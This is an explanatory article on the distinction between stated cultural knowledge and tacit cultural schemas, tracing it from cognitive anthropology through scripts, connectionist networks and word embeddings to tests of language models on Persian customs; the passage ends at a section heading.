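# Cultural knowledge and cultural schemas in language models

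## What cultural knowledge and cultural schemas are

Cognitive anthropology studies how people in different societies think about the things and events around them. The field has long been interested in the difference between what people can say about their culture and the learned patterns by which they perceive, expect and judge without deliberating. Researchers who test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draw on this difference when they ask what a model has learned about a culture from text.

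A guest in an Iranian home refuses the first two offers of food and accepts the third. This custom is part of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness that *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes as obvious to any Iranian child. A visitor can learn the rule from a guidebook and recite it correctly, but at the table still has to remember it, count the offers, and wonder whether it also applies to a restaurant bill. The rule doesn't transfer exactly, since it is proper to pay after some negotiation among peers, but paying in secret when dining with elders gives offence. Someone who grew up in Iran doesn't need to count the offers. They can usually tell whether an offer is ritual or sincere, and they notice when a guest takes the food too soon.

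The visitor has cultural knowledge in the narrow sense of facts about a group's customs, norms and beliefs that a person can state on request. The person who grew up in Iran also has a cultural schema, a learned pattern that members of a group share. A situation activates the schema automatically, and the schema fills in what the situation leaves unstated. A child may have the schema without being able to state the rule. Both terms apply to social norms, which are shared and usually unwritten standards of how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation.

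### How anthropologists came to the idea

In the 1950s, American anthropologists had reason to doubt their own descriptions. Robert Redfield and Oscar Lewis had published very different accounts of the same Mexican village, Tepoztlán, in 1930 and 1951. *Cognitive Anthropology*, by Simova, Robertson and Beasley, recounts that one response was to borrow methods from linguistics and record a people's own categories instead of the ethnographer's. The programme's definition of culture came from Ward Goodenough, who proposed in a 1957 essay that a society's culture is whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably in the eyes of its members.

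Goodenough used "know" broadly. A few years later he wrote of "standards for deciding what is", how one feels about it and how to go about doing things. The methods of the time captured less than this. Researchers asked people for words, mostly for relatives, plants and colours, and arranged the answers in tables of contrasting features. Harold Conklin, who worked among the Hanunóo of the Philippines, reported in 1955 that their colour terms also cover wetness and dryness, and that the consistency of people's answers depended on the kind of material he showed them. Goodenough later found, in an analysis of American kin terms, that several valid models could fit the same data. A table that fits what people say about their relatives may therefore not match how they think about them.

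The idea of a schema came from psychology. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that people reconstruct the past using a mental structure, which he described as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". In the 1970s the cognitive scientists Roger Schank and Robert Abelson brought schemas and scripts into wider use. A script is a schema for a familiar sequence of events, such as a meal in a restaurant. The linguist Charles Fillmore showed why a list of features is not enough to capture what a word means. The pope fits the checklist "unmarried man", but hardly anyone would call him a bachelor, because the word takes for granted a simplified world in which men are expected to marry at a certain age.

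Roy D'Andrade did much to bring these ideas into anthropology. In 1981 he suggested a division of labour in which psychologists would study how people think and anthropologists would study what they think. Ross and Medin (2011), in *Culture and Cognition*, object that the proposal became an excuse for each discipline to ignore the other, and that the two questions cannot be separated. Part of their evidence comes from fishermen in Wisconsin, whose knowledge of fish affected how they reasoned about them. When sorting local fish into groups, both European-American and Menominee fishermen sorted by biological kind and by their goals, but the Menominee fishermen also showed a strong tendency to sort by ecological relationships. Such cultural differences remained when the researchers controlled for expertise.

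*The Development of Cognitive Anthropology* (D'Andrade, 1995) gives an example of a schema that differs between societies. The English word *writing* brings to mind a writer, an implement, a surface and, for nearly everyone, language. Translators usually render the Japanese *kaku* as "writing", but *kaku* also includes tracing a doodle or a picture. A bilingual dictionary equates the two words but omits this difference in what listeners expect.

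Strauss and Quinn (1997) give the fullest statement of the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Cultural Meaning*, which draws on neural network models of learning to explain how people internalise experience. By then, phrases like "the culture of the X" seemed old-fashioned because they suggested that all the members of a group thought alike and had done so for centuries. Strauss and Quinn accepted this criticism but kept part of the older view, that human action rests on "highly stable, pervasive, and motivating assumptions" which people within a group can share widely. In their account, people with similar social experiences come to share schemas, and meanings rest on those schemas.

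Their chapter *Schema theory and connectionism* illustrates this with two imaginary beer commercials. One shows a party of attractive, well-mannered people around thirty, the other a group of potbellied lumberjacks telling jokes. Most American readers will guess that the partygoers went to college, that the lumberjacks did not, and that the first beer costs more. They will also have assumed that the lumberjacks are men, and may have pictured them in flannel shirts. The description includes none of these details. Readers supply them from their schemas for lumberjacks, social class, beer and television advertising, usually without noticing.

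Sociologists have since taken up the term. In *Cultural Schemas*, Andrei Boutyline and Laura Soter define cultural schemas as "socially shared heuristic representations deployable in automatic cognition". *Heuristic* here means that a schema is a useful shortcut that can be wrong in a particular case, such as that of a lumberjack with a doctorate.

### Four contrasts, and where they come apart

Writers who separate cultural knowledge from cultural schemas usually draw four contrasts. Unlike facts, which people can state, schemas tend to go unstated. They are activated by the situation rather than retrieved when someone asks, and learned through repeated experience rather than by being told. They can also move a person to act, whereas facts are neutral. All four contrasts agree in the case of the visitor and the Iranian host, but they may not in other cases.

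Some norms are hard to put into words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of how far apart people stand when they talk. Nobody can state this norm precisely as a single rule, people follow it without knowing that they do, and if asked for their reasons, they make them up afterwards. Other schemas are almost entirely verbal. Claudia Strauss interviewed North Carolinians about immigration for a study she discusses in *The Complexity of Culture in Persons* (2018), and identified 23 schemas in their remarks. One was the idea of the United States as a land of opportunity, which speaker after speaker expressed with the same catchphrase, "a better life". They had evidently learned it nearly verbatim from other people. The speakers also assumed, without seeing any need to say so, that the world consists of nation-states with fixed borders.

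How a person learned a norm also does not determine whether they now hold it as an explicit rule or an implicit one. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, rehearsal can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. The visitor who stays in Iran for ten years may start by following the guidebook and end up accepting the third offer without thinking, and may well still know the explicit rule.

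Motivation also varies independently of the other contrasts. Simova and colleagues retell an example from Strauss and Quinn about a woman who, as a girl, learned to associate mothers with kitchens and also noticed that her own mother felt stuck there. Her brother did not notice this. As an adult, she deliberately arranges her marriage differently, but she and her husband fall back into her parents' pattern when they are not paying attention. The consciously held idea motivates her, while the habit persists against her wishes. In the introduction to their book, Strauss and Quinn also mention everyday practices and understandings that contradict what people consciously believe they are doing. An anthropologist who only asked questions would record these beliefs and miss the practices that contradict them.

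### Knowing how, and culture without words

Gilbert Ryle drew the best-known related distinction in philosophy. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that intelligent action does not always consist in first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further rule, the person would never get started. In Ryle's chess example, a boy who can recite the rules but cannot make the moves does not know how to play, while another boy may learn to play by watching, without ever hearing the rules.

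The guidebook visitor resembles the boy who recites. But a schema is not quite a skill, because it includes assumptions that can be true or false. The assumption that lumberjacks are men, for example, shapes what a viewer sees in an advertisement even if the viewer does nothing. Ryle's knowing-how therefore fits cultural performance better than it fits cultural expectations.

In *Improving Cultural Analysis* (2017), the sociologist Omar Lizardo distinguished declarative culture, which a person can put into words, from nondeclarative culture, which shows only in how the person responds. He took the terms from research on memory. People can acquire declarative culture quickly, from a few exposures and through language, while nondeclarative culture builds up slowly over many encounters. Lizardo also allowed that a person may hold a piece of culture in both modes or only one, which fits the case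 of the long-staying visitor. His terms are the closest equivalent in sociology to cultural knowledge and cultural schemas, and they have the advantage of not labeling only one of the two "knowledge."

### Two meanings of "embodied"

Discussions of schemas often describe them as embodied, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the first sense, a pattern is embodied if practice has built it into a person's habits and perception, so that it works without the person thinking about it. Examples are an accent and the feeling that a guest has accepted an offer too soon. In the second sense, knowledge is embodied if it depends on having senses and a body that moves, as knowing how hard to grip when shaking hands would. This sense is closer to the concern of embodied cognition, which *Culture and Cognitive Science* (De Block, 2022) lists among the alternatives and extensions to the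 view of the mind as a kind of computer program.

The difference matters a great deal for a machine, because a system without a body could in principle acquire patterns through repetition that then operate automatically, but not anything that depends on muscles or touch. Whether a schema is embodied in the second sense has to be decided case by case, and the answer may differ between table manners and assumptions about lumberjacks. Ross and Medin use the term more loosely than either sense, calling thinking "situated or embodied" when it takes place in a specific social and physical context and bears on a person's life.

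### What a fluent answer leaves open

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then tune it to serve as an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on signals that reward some answers over others, such as people's ratings or automatic checks of whether a solution is correct. Any cultural knowledge or schemas the model has are stored in these same numbers, since no one enters a list of customs or installs a schema at any stage. The usual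 evidence for them is the text the model writes.

A language model's training text contains culture both as stated rules and as behaviour. Guidebooks and encyclopaedias state the rule of the third offer in *taarof*, while novels, letters and online arguments show people following it, getting it wrong and taking offence, often without naming it. A model may be drawing on the guidebooks alone when it explains *taarof* correctly. If it continues a dinner scene correctly, it may have learned the pattern behind many such scenes or may be closely following one scene in its training text, and the output can look the same either way.

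*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) assumes that much cultural knowledge already exists "implicitly" in language models, and aims to extract it through prompts as chains of if-then statements. "Implicit" here means that nobody has yet asked for the knowledge, so even a plain fact can be implicit. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that writing to a model in a given language is often not enough to produce answers suited to the culture, and that stating the cultural context helps. In a person, the situation activates a schema without anyone naming the culture. If a model answers in keeping with a culture only after someone names it, the model is closer to retrieving knowledge on request than to using a schema in this way.

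Sakhaeirad and colleagues use almost the same pair of terms for language models, "cultural facts" and "cultural schemas". Their test, DivanBench, covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions with 315 questions. A hundred are multiple-choice questions about facts, such as which fruit belongs on the table on Yalda night (the pomegranate). Another 53 describe a situation for the model to interpret. The remaining 162 are short scenes in matched pairs, one in which people follow a custom and one in which they break it, and the model has to classify each scene as consistent with tradition or not. Seven open models of between 7 and 12 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, averaged 76.7% on the facts and 55.4% on the situations. Six of the seven were much better at accepting scenes that followed custom than at rejecting violations. Gemma3-12B accepted 92% of the scenes that followed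 custom but rejected only 31% of those that broke it.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised facts without acquiring the schemas, which in their view require "embodied social learning". The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they wrote the questions from their own experience of Iranian life and report no scores from other Iranians. The questions about situations may simply be harder than the questions about facts. Some of the situations also require factual knowledge. In one, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, and the right answer depends on knowing that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A model that reasons from the stated classification to the answer shows a useful ability to apply cultural knowledge, but does not show that it has an automatic expectation.

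A model's tendency to answer yes also affects the yes-or-no results. Llama3.1-8B accepted 63% of the correct scenes and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2-8B, a version of the same model with further training on Persian text, accepted 91% and rejected 30%. The average of the two figures is 68% for Llama3.1-8B and 60.5% for Dorna2-8B, so Dorna2-8B is somewhat worse at telling the scenes apart, but most of the change reflects a greater tendency to answer yes.

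The study cites Bradd Shore's *Culture in Mind* (1996) and Strauss and Quinn for its opposition between facts and schemas. Anthropologists do not generally oppose the two so firmly. Shore described "cultural model", a term close to "cultural schema", as a catchall for "many different kinds of cultural knowledge", and Goodenough's definition already covered both facts and schemas. In this broader usage, the Iranian host and the visitor both have cultural knowledge, but the host has more kinds of it. The sharper opposition appears mainly in debates about machines, where most writers express it in related terms. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) contrasts culture as a process with culture as a collection of trivia, and *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) contrasts "embodied social experience" with statistical learning from language. These contrasts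 overlap with the one between facts and schemas but do not match it exactly. The second concerns how a norm is learned, so a schema learned from text would count as statistical learning.

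## How a schema fills in what is not said

A reader who assumes that the lumberjacks in a beer commercial are men is using a schema to fill in something the description left out. In the 1970s, AI researchers tried to reproduce this ability by writing schemas by hand for a computer program to use. A decade later, four cognitive scientists described a network that filled in missing details even though nobody had written a schema into it. Strauss and Quinn based their theory of culture on networks of this kind, to which today's language models are distantly related.

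### Scripts written by hand

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, at Yale, described what people expect to happen in a restaurant as a script with fixed parts, which Bower (1979) lists. The script has roles such as customer and waiter, props such as the menu and the bill, and entry conditions such as being hungry. Its scenes follow a set order in which each action makes the next one possible. It ends with normal results, such as the customer no longer being hungry.

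The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used the restaurant script to answer questions about short stories. In an example from Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975), a hostess seats John and hands him a menu. He orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story does not mention eating or a bill. Asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", and asked who paid the bill, it answered "John".

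SAM produced these answers by matching each sentence of the story to an event in the script. It then inserted the events that the script places between the matched ones, so that ordering led to serving, serving to eating, and eating to the bill. If the story did not identify who did something, SAM used a default, such as the waiter bringing the bill.

The script also helped to choose between correct answers. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM replied that the hostess did. It would also have been true that the waiter gave John a bill, but few people would find that answer natural. In the script, every customer gets a menu, but who hands it over can vary. Lehnert's rule was to treat the part that varies as the point of the question.

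The method worked only as long as the story followed the script. In another of Lehnert's examples, John's chair collapses, he breaks his wrist, and he sues the restaurant. People see the connection at once, but nothing in the restaurant script covers it. They also know that smoke from a barbecue pit is normal in a steak house and that smoke from a wall is not. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could put in a script for every possible story. They assumed that people also have more general ways of planning for situations they have rarely met.

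A script like SAM's fills in what is unstated, as a schema does, but people learn schemas, whereas programmers wrote SAM's restaurant script. Anyone could print the script out and read it. In this respect, SAM was more like the guidebook visitor at the Iranian dinner than the host, though it looked up each step very quickly.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) describes a man who orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether the man ate the hamburger, but a reader infers that he did not. Searle accepted that Schank's programs could answer such questions the way people do. He used the programs as his example of what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, but he had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind.

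He then imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. He does not know that they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. If the instructions are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of the stories. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program does not understand them either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

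The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the instructions and the paper he works on, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1984 thought experiment that supports Searle's critics, in which Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons do not understand English and would find it implausible that they do so collectively, but Cole understands it. Likewise, the man's failure to understand Chinese may not be evidence that the system fails to. Cole's example shows that a whole can understand what its parts do not, but not that the system in the room understands Chinese. Searle complained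 that his critics had no evidence for that except the correct answers.

This dispute is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system that processes them. Searle's argument does not depend on denying the narrower claim that the system has a pattern that fills in unstated events. A program could therefore have a schema in this limited sense while philosophers still disagreed about whether it understood anything. Searle also intended his argument to cover every computer simulation of the mind, so replacing the script with a network would not have satisfied him.

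### A network with no stored schemas

The practical problem with scripts was their rigidity. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) describes the difficulty of making a schema structured enough to support inferences but flexible enough to fit situations that nobody foresaw. David Rumelhart had tried writing schemas in several formats, including grammar-like rules and small procedures, and had come to consider them all inadequate. The defaults were particularly hard to get right because they depend on one another. For example, someone who hears that a bedroom is very large will also revise their guess about the furniture.

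The group's solution was to have each schema emerge when it is needed from the interaction of many simple units, instead of storing it. "Schemata are not things", they wrote. They called computation by many such units at once parallel distributed processing (PDP).

They demonstrated the idea with rooms. They chose 40 descriptors, including *ceiling*, *sofa*, *toaster*, *bathtub* and five sizes from *very small* to *very large*. They asked two people to imagine an office and say whether each descriptor fitted it, do the same for a living room, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, then start again with another office. This gave them 16 descriptions of each type of room, 80 in all. They did not intend this as a formal experiment, and they altered the data slightly to bring out certain points. The room network therefore shows that a mechanism can work, but it is not evidence that people's minds use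 it.

In the network, each descriptor has a unit, whose activation runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A number called a weight connects each pair of units. The researchers could have let the network learn its weights from the descriptions, but they took a shortcut and calculated them from how often two descriptors, *i* and *j*, occurred together:

wᵢⱼ = ln [ p(both) × p(neither) / ( p(only *i*) × p(only *j*) ) ]

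Here p is the proportion of descriptions, and ln is the natural logarithm, which is zero when the fraction equals one. (The chapter turns the fraction upside down and puts a minus sign in front, which gives the same number.) Descriptors that tend to be present or absent together, such as *stove* and *refrigerator*, get a positive weight. Those that tend to exclude each other get a negative weight, and unrelated ones get a weight of zero. Each unit also has a bias, which reflects how common the descriptor is overall:

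biasᵢ = ln [ p(present) / p(absent) ]

Suppose that, of 100 social occasions, 25 have both dark clothes and low voices, 20 have only dark clothes, 20 have only low voices and 35 have neither. The weight between the two features is ln (25 × 35 / (20 × 20)), or about 0.8. Dark clothes appear on 45 occasions and are absent from 55, so their bias is ln (45/55), or about −0.2.

To use the network, the researchers fixed one or more units at 1, which they called clamping, and let the computer update the others one at a time in random order. For each unit, the computer first adds up the influences on it:

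netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + inputᵢ + biasᵢ

In this formula, aⱼ is the activation of another unit, and the input is any evidence from outside the network. If the net input is positive, the unit's activation rises by netᵢ × (1 − aᵢ). Otherwise it changes by netᵢ × aᵢ, which moves it towards zero. The activation always stays between 0 and 1.

These small local steps have an effect on the network as a whole. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems*, a later tutorial that comes with software for running such networks, defines the "goodness" of a state as follows, counting each pair of units once:

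G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ aᵢ inputᵢ + Σ aᵢ biasᵢ

Goodness is high when units with positive weights between them are on together and units with negative weights between them are not. When one unit changes, goodness changes by that unit's net input multiplied by the change in its activation. Because the rule always moves a unit in the direction of its net input, no step can lower the goodness. The units update one at a time because otherwise two units with a strong negative weight between them might both switch on, then both switch off, and so on indefinitely. The physicist John Hopfield proved in 1982 that when networks with symmetric weights update one unit at a time by such a rule, goodness rises until it reaches a peak and the network stops changing. This may not be the highest peak, because the network only moves uphill from where it started.

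### A worked example

Four features of a social occasion are enough to illustrate the process. All the weights and biases in this table are invented, and those for dark clothes and low voices match the figures above.

| | Dark clothes | Low voices | Flowers | Dancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes | | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Low voices | 0.8 | | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Flowers | 0.2 | 0.4 | | 0.6 |
| Dancing | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 | |
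| Bias | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Suppose we know only that the guests are wearing dark clothes. We clamp the unit for dark clothes at 1, start the other three at 0, and update them in an order chosen to make the process easy to follow.

| Step | Unit | Net input | New activation | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | −0.20 |
| 1 | Flowers | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | Low voices | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
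| 3 | Flowers | 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.60) − 0.3 = 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Dancing | −0.5 − (1.2 × 0.60) + (0.6 × 0.14) − 0.2 = −1.34 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Low voices | 0.8 + (0.4 × 0.14) − 0.2 = 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Flowers | 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.86) − 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With further updates, low voices and flowers approach 1, dancing stays at 0, and the goodness approaches 0.7. The result looks like a funeral, though no unit stands for funerals. In step 1, dark clothes alone were not enough to switch on flowers, since people also wear dark clothes to the office, but once low voices had come on, the two features together were enough.

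If we clamp dancing instead, flowers switch on while dark clothes and low voices stay off, and the occasion looks more like a wedding. If we clamp both dark clothes and dancing, flowers switch on again. Low voices now receive 0.8 from dark clothes, 0.4 from flowers, −1.2 from dancing and −0.2 from their bias, a total of −0.2, so they stay off. We might call this a black-tie wedding. Its goodness is only −0.4 because dark clothes and dancing fit together badly.

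### Defaults, fit and blends

The room network behaved the same way on a larger scale. Rumelhart and colleagues clamped *ceiling* and *oven*, using *ceiling* to indicate that the subject was a room. *Coffee-cup* came on weakly, followed by *sink* and *refrigerator*, then *small*, *toaster* and *coffeepot*. The network settled on a typical kitchen, with a clock, drapes and a telephone. Its forty units, which can each be on or off, have about a trillion possible combinations, but when the researchers clamped *ceiling* and one other descriptor, the network always settled into one of five, each corresponding to a type of room.

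The network's defaults depended on one another, which the written schemas had failed to capture. Its default bedroom was medium-sized, but when the researchers clamped *bed* and *sofa* on together, it settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. Nobody had written a schema for luxurious bedrooms, and none of the five standard rooms matched this one.

Small patterns also formed inside the large ones. The default office had no window or drapes, but if either came on, the goodness was higher with the other on too. The pair therefore behaved like a small schema that could be part of several kinds of room.

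In such a network, a room fits to a higher or lower degree, called its goodness, rather than passing or failing a checklist. A mixture of bedroom and office scored higher than a mixture of either with a kitchen. The pope passes the checklist for a bachelor but could be a poor fit in such a network. Strong outside evidence can also push a network into an interpretation that makes no sense. The chapter's simplest example is a network that interprets a line drawing of a cube, which people can see as facing either left or right. The network nearly always settled on one of the two, but with strong inputs it occasionally produced an impossible cube with two front faces.

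The room network contains 780 weights, one for each pair of its 40 descriptors, and 40 biases, but no rule such as "kitchens have ovens". Because it has so few numbers and its units are named after household objects, a patient reader could still work out much of what it would do. Larger networks are harder to read. Paul Smolensky, one of the chapter's four authors, argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the units of such models correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A more realistic version of the room network would likewise represent a television as a pattern over many units.

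This simple network also has weaknesses that matter for customs. It has one unit for each kind of object, so it cannot represent two chairs, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot represent order, which scripts handle easily and the custom of accepting the third offer requires. Rumelhart and colleagues suggest handling sequences by letting the network's output change its surroundings, which then provide a new input. They built a network that plays noughts and crosses by settling on a move, receiving the opponent's reply and settling again. A second network predicted the replies, so the two could also play an imaginary game. At an Iranian dinner, each new offer would be a new input, but the network would need some record of the earlier offers to respond correctly to the third.

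Norms pose a further difficulty because weights calculated from what occurs together reflect what is common, which may not be what is proper. A guest in a green tie and a guest who takes food at the first offer might both lower the goodness of a dinner scene, but only the second gives offence. To distinguish the improper from the unusual, a network would need to learn from people's reactions as well as their actions.

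### Why Strauss and Quinn adopted the network

Strauss and Quinn faced a dilemma about cultural meanings much like the one about schemas. They argue that these meanings are neither fixed nor constantly revised, and the network account explains how this is possible.

On this account, a schema is durable because the network's weights change slowly. If the weights build up over thousands of meals, one unusual meal hardly changes them, so the schema can survive for decades. The schema is also flexible, because the network computes a new pattern of activation from the weights and the situation each time. The same weights can therefore produce the pattern for an ordinary bedroom on one occasion and a luxurious one on another.

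The account also explains how people can share a schema that nobody has taught them. Two children who grow up in similar homes will see similar things occur together, and their networks will come to respond alike. Their experiences will still differ in places, so they will share the schema only in part. If homes change, the next generation's schemas can change too, without anyone deciding to revise a rule.

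The same mechanism explains why the woman who grew up associating mothers with kitchens falls back into her parents' pattern against her wishes. A conscious decision does not by itself undo connections built up over years.

The room network explains less about why cultural ideas move people to act. It can fill in the missing features of a kitchen, but nothing in it makes a kitchen preferable to an office. An account of internalisation therefore has to add feelings and goals to the network. That may be possible, for example with units that represent them, but the room example does not show how.

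### From the room network to language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that differs from the room network in most technical respects. The model divides a text into words or fragments of words and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. The lists pass through a fixed sequence of layers. In each layer, a process called attention calculates how much each position in the text should draw on the earlier ones, and the layer adjusts the lists accordingly. The final layer gives a probability for each possible next fragment. The computer then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

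In the room network, the weight between *bed* and *sofa* is the same whatever else is in the room. A transformer's weights are also fixed while it is in use, but the strength of the attention between two words depends on the rest of the text. This makes a transformer far better at handling order and repetition, such as telling a first offer from a third. The room network settles into a stable state by climbing a goodness function, while a transformer makes one pass through its layers for each fragment of text and produces probabilities, so it can treat several continuations as plausible at once.

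The room network's weights reflect how often descriptors occurred together, whereas a language model's weights come from predicting text and from later tuning. An assistant's reply to a question about a dinner therefore depends on both the descriptions of dinners in its training text and which answers its developers rewarded.

In Rumelhart and colleagues' general account, a network learns by adjusting its connection strengths, and it can keep learning for as long as it has new experience, as people do. Someone who moves to Iran, for example, continues to learn from every dinner. A language model's weights normally stay the same after its release until the developers train it again. The model can use a correction during a conversation, but the correction has no effect afterward unless someone saves it and supplies it again. If table manners change between training runs, the model's predictions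 will be out of date.

A closer parallel is the use of language for thinking. The 1986 chapter suggests that people sometimes use their own words as new input, in a kind of conversation with themselves, and that the words they choose affect what they think next. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering also processes its own words as input. This makes its answers harder to interpret, because a model that first writes down the rule of *taarof* and then counts the offers may reach the right answer the way the guidebook visitor does.

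Both kinds of network fill in missing details based on the whole context, without needing a stored statement of a rule. A language model could therefore have a cultural schema for a custom that it describes badly. To test for one, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the model's predictions change with it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* treats human norm-following itself as pattern completion, which makes the comparison closer still.

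Calling a model a "neural network" is little evidence that it works like a brain. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* places models like the room network at a level between symbolic programs and models of actual neurons, and a transformer is no closer to the brain merely because it is larger. A network that can complete patterns also has not necessarily learned the patterns of a particular society, since that depends on what it learned from. Everything in the room network came from two people's answers to questions about forty words, not from pictures.

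## Learning schemas from text

The room network was based on descriptions that listed what rooms contain, but ordinary writing seldom does this. A novelist rarely mentions that a kitchen has an oven, because readers assume it. Schemas may be hard to learn from text if they consist largely of what people leave unsaid. Naomi Quinn nevertheless inferred some of Americans' unstated assumptions about marriage from the way they talked about it. Sociologists have since trained neural networks on large collections of text to see whether a network with no previous knowledge can learn such assumptions too.

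### Assumptions behind talk about marriage

Quinn (1982), in *Metaphors for Marriage in Our Culture*, analysed interviews with 11 American married couples. The 22 spouses gave an average of 15 or 16 hour-long interviews each. Quinn's evidence was the metaphors they used.

Each person's metaphors seemed at first to vary widely. One husband said that he and his wife had "forged a lifetime proposition", called marriage "a do-it-yourself project" and spoke elsewhere of a cornerstone. These expressions come from metalwork, carpentry and masonry, but each involves someone making a thing that lasts, so Quinn grouped them under one model, marriage as building a durable product. Another husband talked about a marriage "getting off the track" and about trying to run his own down the middle, and she grouped these expressions as travel.

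She then compared the models across people, and the vast majority fell into two classes. In some, marriage was an activity that takes effort, such as work, a struggle, an investment or a journey. In others, it was a relationship between two parties, such as a partnership or two crossing paths. People were very likely to use both, and the effort usually solved a problem that the relationship posed. The husband who talked about building thought of himself and his wife as a couple, which to him meant a permanent one, so they had to build their marriage to last. For the husband who saw marriage as two crossing paths, staying on course meant balancing time together and time apart. A third husband pictured the spouses as objects moving in space that might lose contact, and his remedy was "miles of talking".

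English allows a speaker to describe marriage as a lottery win or a spell of good weather, neither of which takes effort. Quinn concluded that an unstated theory was limiting the choice of metaphors, namely that a lasting attachment between two people takes effort to achieve or secure.

The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the analyst's judgment. Quinn decided which expressions belonged together, and her short paper does not report whether anyone else grouped them the same way. She also belonged to the culture she was studying, so she may have supplied some of the assumptions herself. She wrote that she could only speculate about whether people elsewhere also view marriage as a problem with a solution.

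The sociologist Ann Swidler interviewed Americans about love and marriage in the same period and heard very similar things, but explained them differently. In her view, people draw on a "tool kit" of public codes rather than an internalised complex of meanings about marriage, and the institution of marriage accounts for how they think about love. In a 2018 chapter, Quinn replied that Swidler's method was unsystematic and missed both the assumptions that gave the interviews their pattern and how those assumptions motivate people. Similar transcripts can therefore suggest either a schema in each speaker's mind or a stock of phrases that everyone can borrow, and a learner with only the text could pick up the pattern in either case.

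### A network trained on the news

Quinn knew American culture before she read any transcripts, whereas Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, used a learner that began with random numbers. They wanted to explain how public culture, such as a newspaper, becomes private culture, the meanings in a person's head (called "personal culture" in the version published in 2022). They proposed that people learn schemas from what they read, and that word2vec can model how they do it. Word2vec, a program from 2013, uses a small neural network to produce word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

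They chose body weight as their case study. Earlier research had described how American news presents fatness as a moral failing and a problem of the poor, and other research had found similar views among Americans. A 2014 experiment by Abigail Saguy and colleagues found that the way a news article presented obesity could increase readers' prejudice against fat people. Nobody had explained how people learn these views from the news.

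The researchers collected 103,581 *New York Times* articles from January 1980 to July 2016 that contained at least one of nine words, such as "obese", "diet" or "fitness". After they removed articles that mentioned recipes, about 95,000 remained, containing about 93 million words.

During training, the program hides one word at a time and predicts it from up to ten words on either side. In a shortened example from the study, "obesity is ? for health", the network has to guess the missing word. Every word in the vocabulary has two vectors, or lists of 500 numbers. The program uses one when the word is part of the context and the other when the word is a candidate for the gap. It averages the vectors of the context words into a single vector, *h*. Then it multiplies *h* by the vector *u* of each candidate word *w*, number by number, and adds up the products:

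score(w) = h · u(w)

The scores become probabilities as follows:

P(w) = exp(score(w)) / Σᵥ exp(score(v))

The sum runs over every word *v* in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. After each guess, the program adjusts the vectors towards the right answer, as in training a language model. Computing the full sum every time would be slow with a vocabulary of 81,250 words and phrases, so the researchers used a standard shortcut in which the network only learns to tell the real word from five random ones.

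Words that help predict the same missing words end up with similar vectors, even though nobody tells the program what any word means. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. "Obese" and "overweight" had a cosine of 0.80, and each was the other's nearest neighbour.

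Arseniev-Koehler and Foster argue that word2vec learns more like people do than older methods do. Those methods need a complete table of word counts first, while word2vec learns from one snippet at a time and from its own errors. It also spreads a word's meaning over many numbers, like the networks on which Strauss and Quinn based their theory. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster warn against overstating the similarity, since their network has a few hundred artificial neurons and a brain has around 86 billion. People also already have schemas when they read a newspaper.

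### Building a dimension from pairs of words

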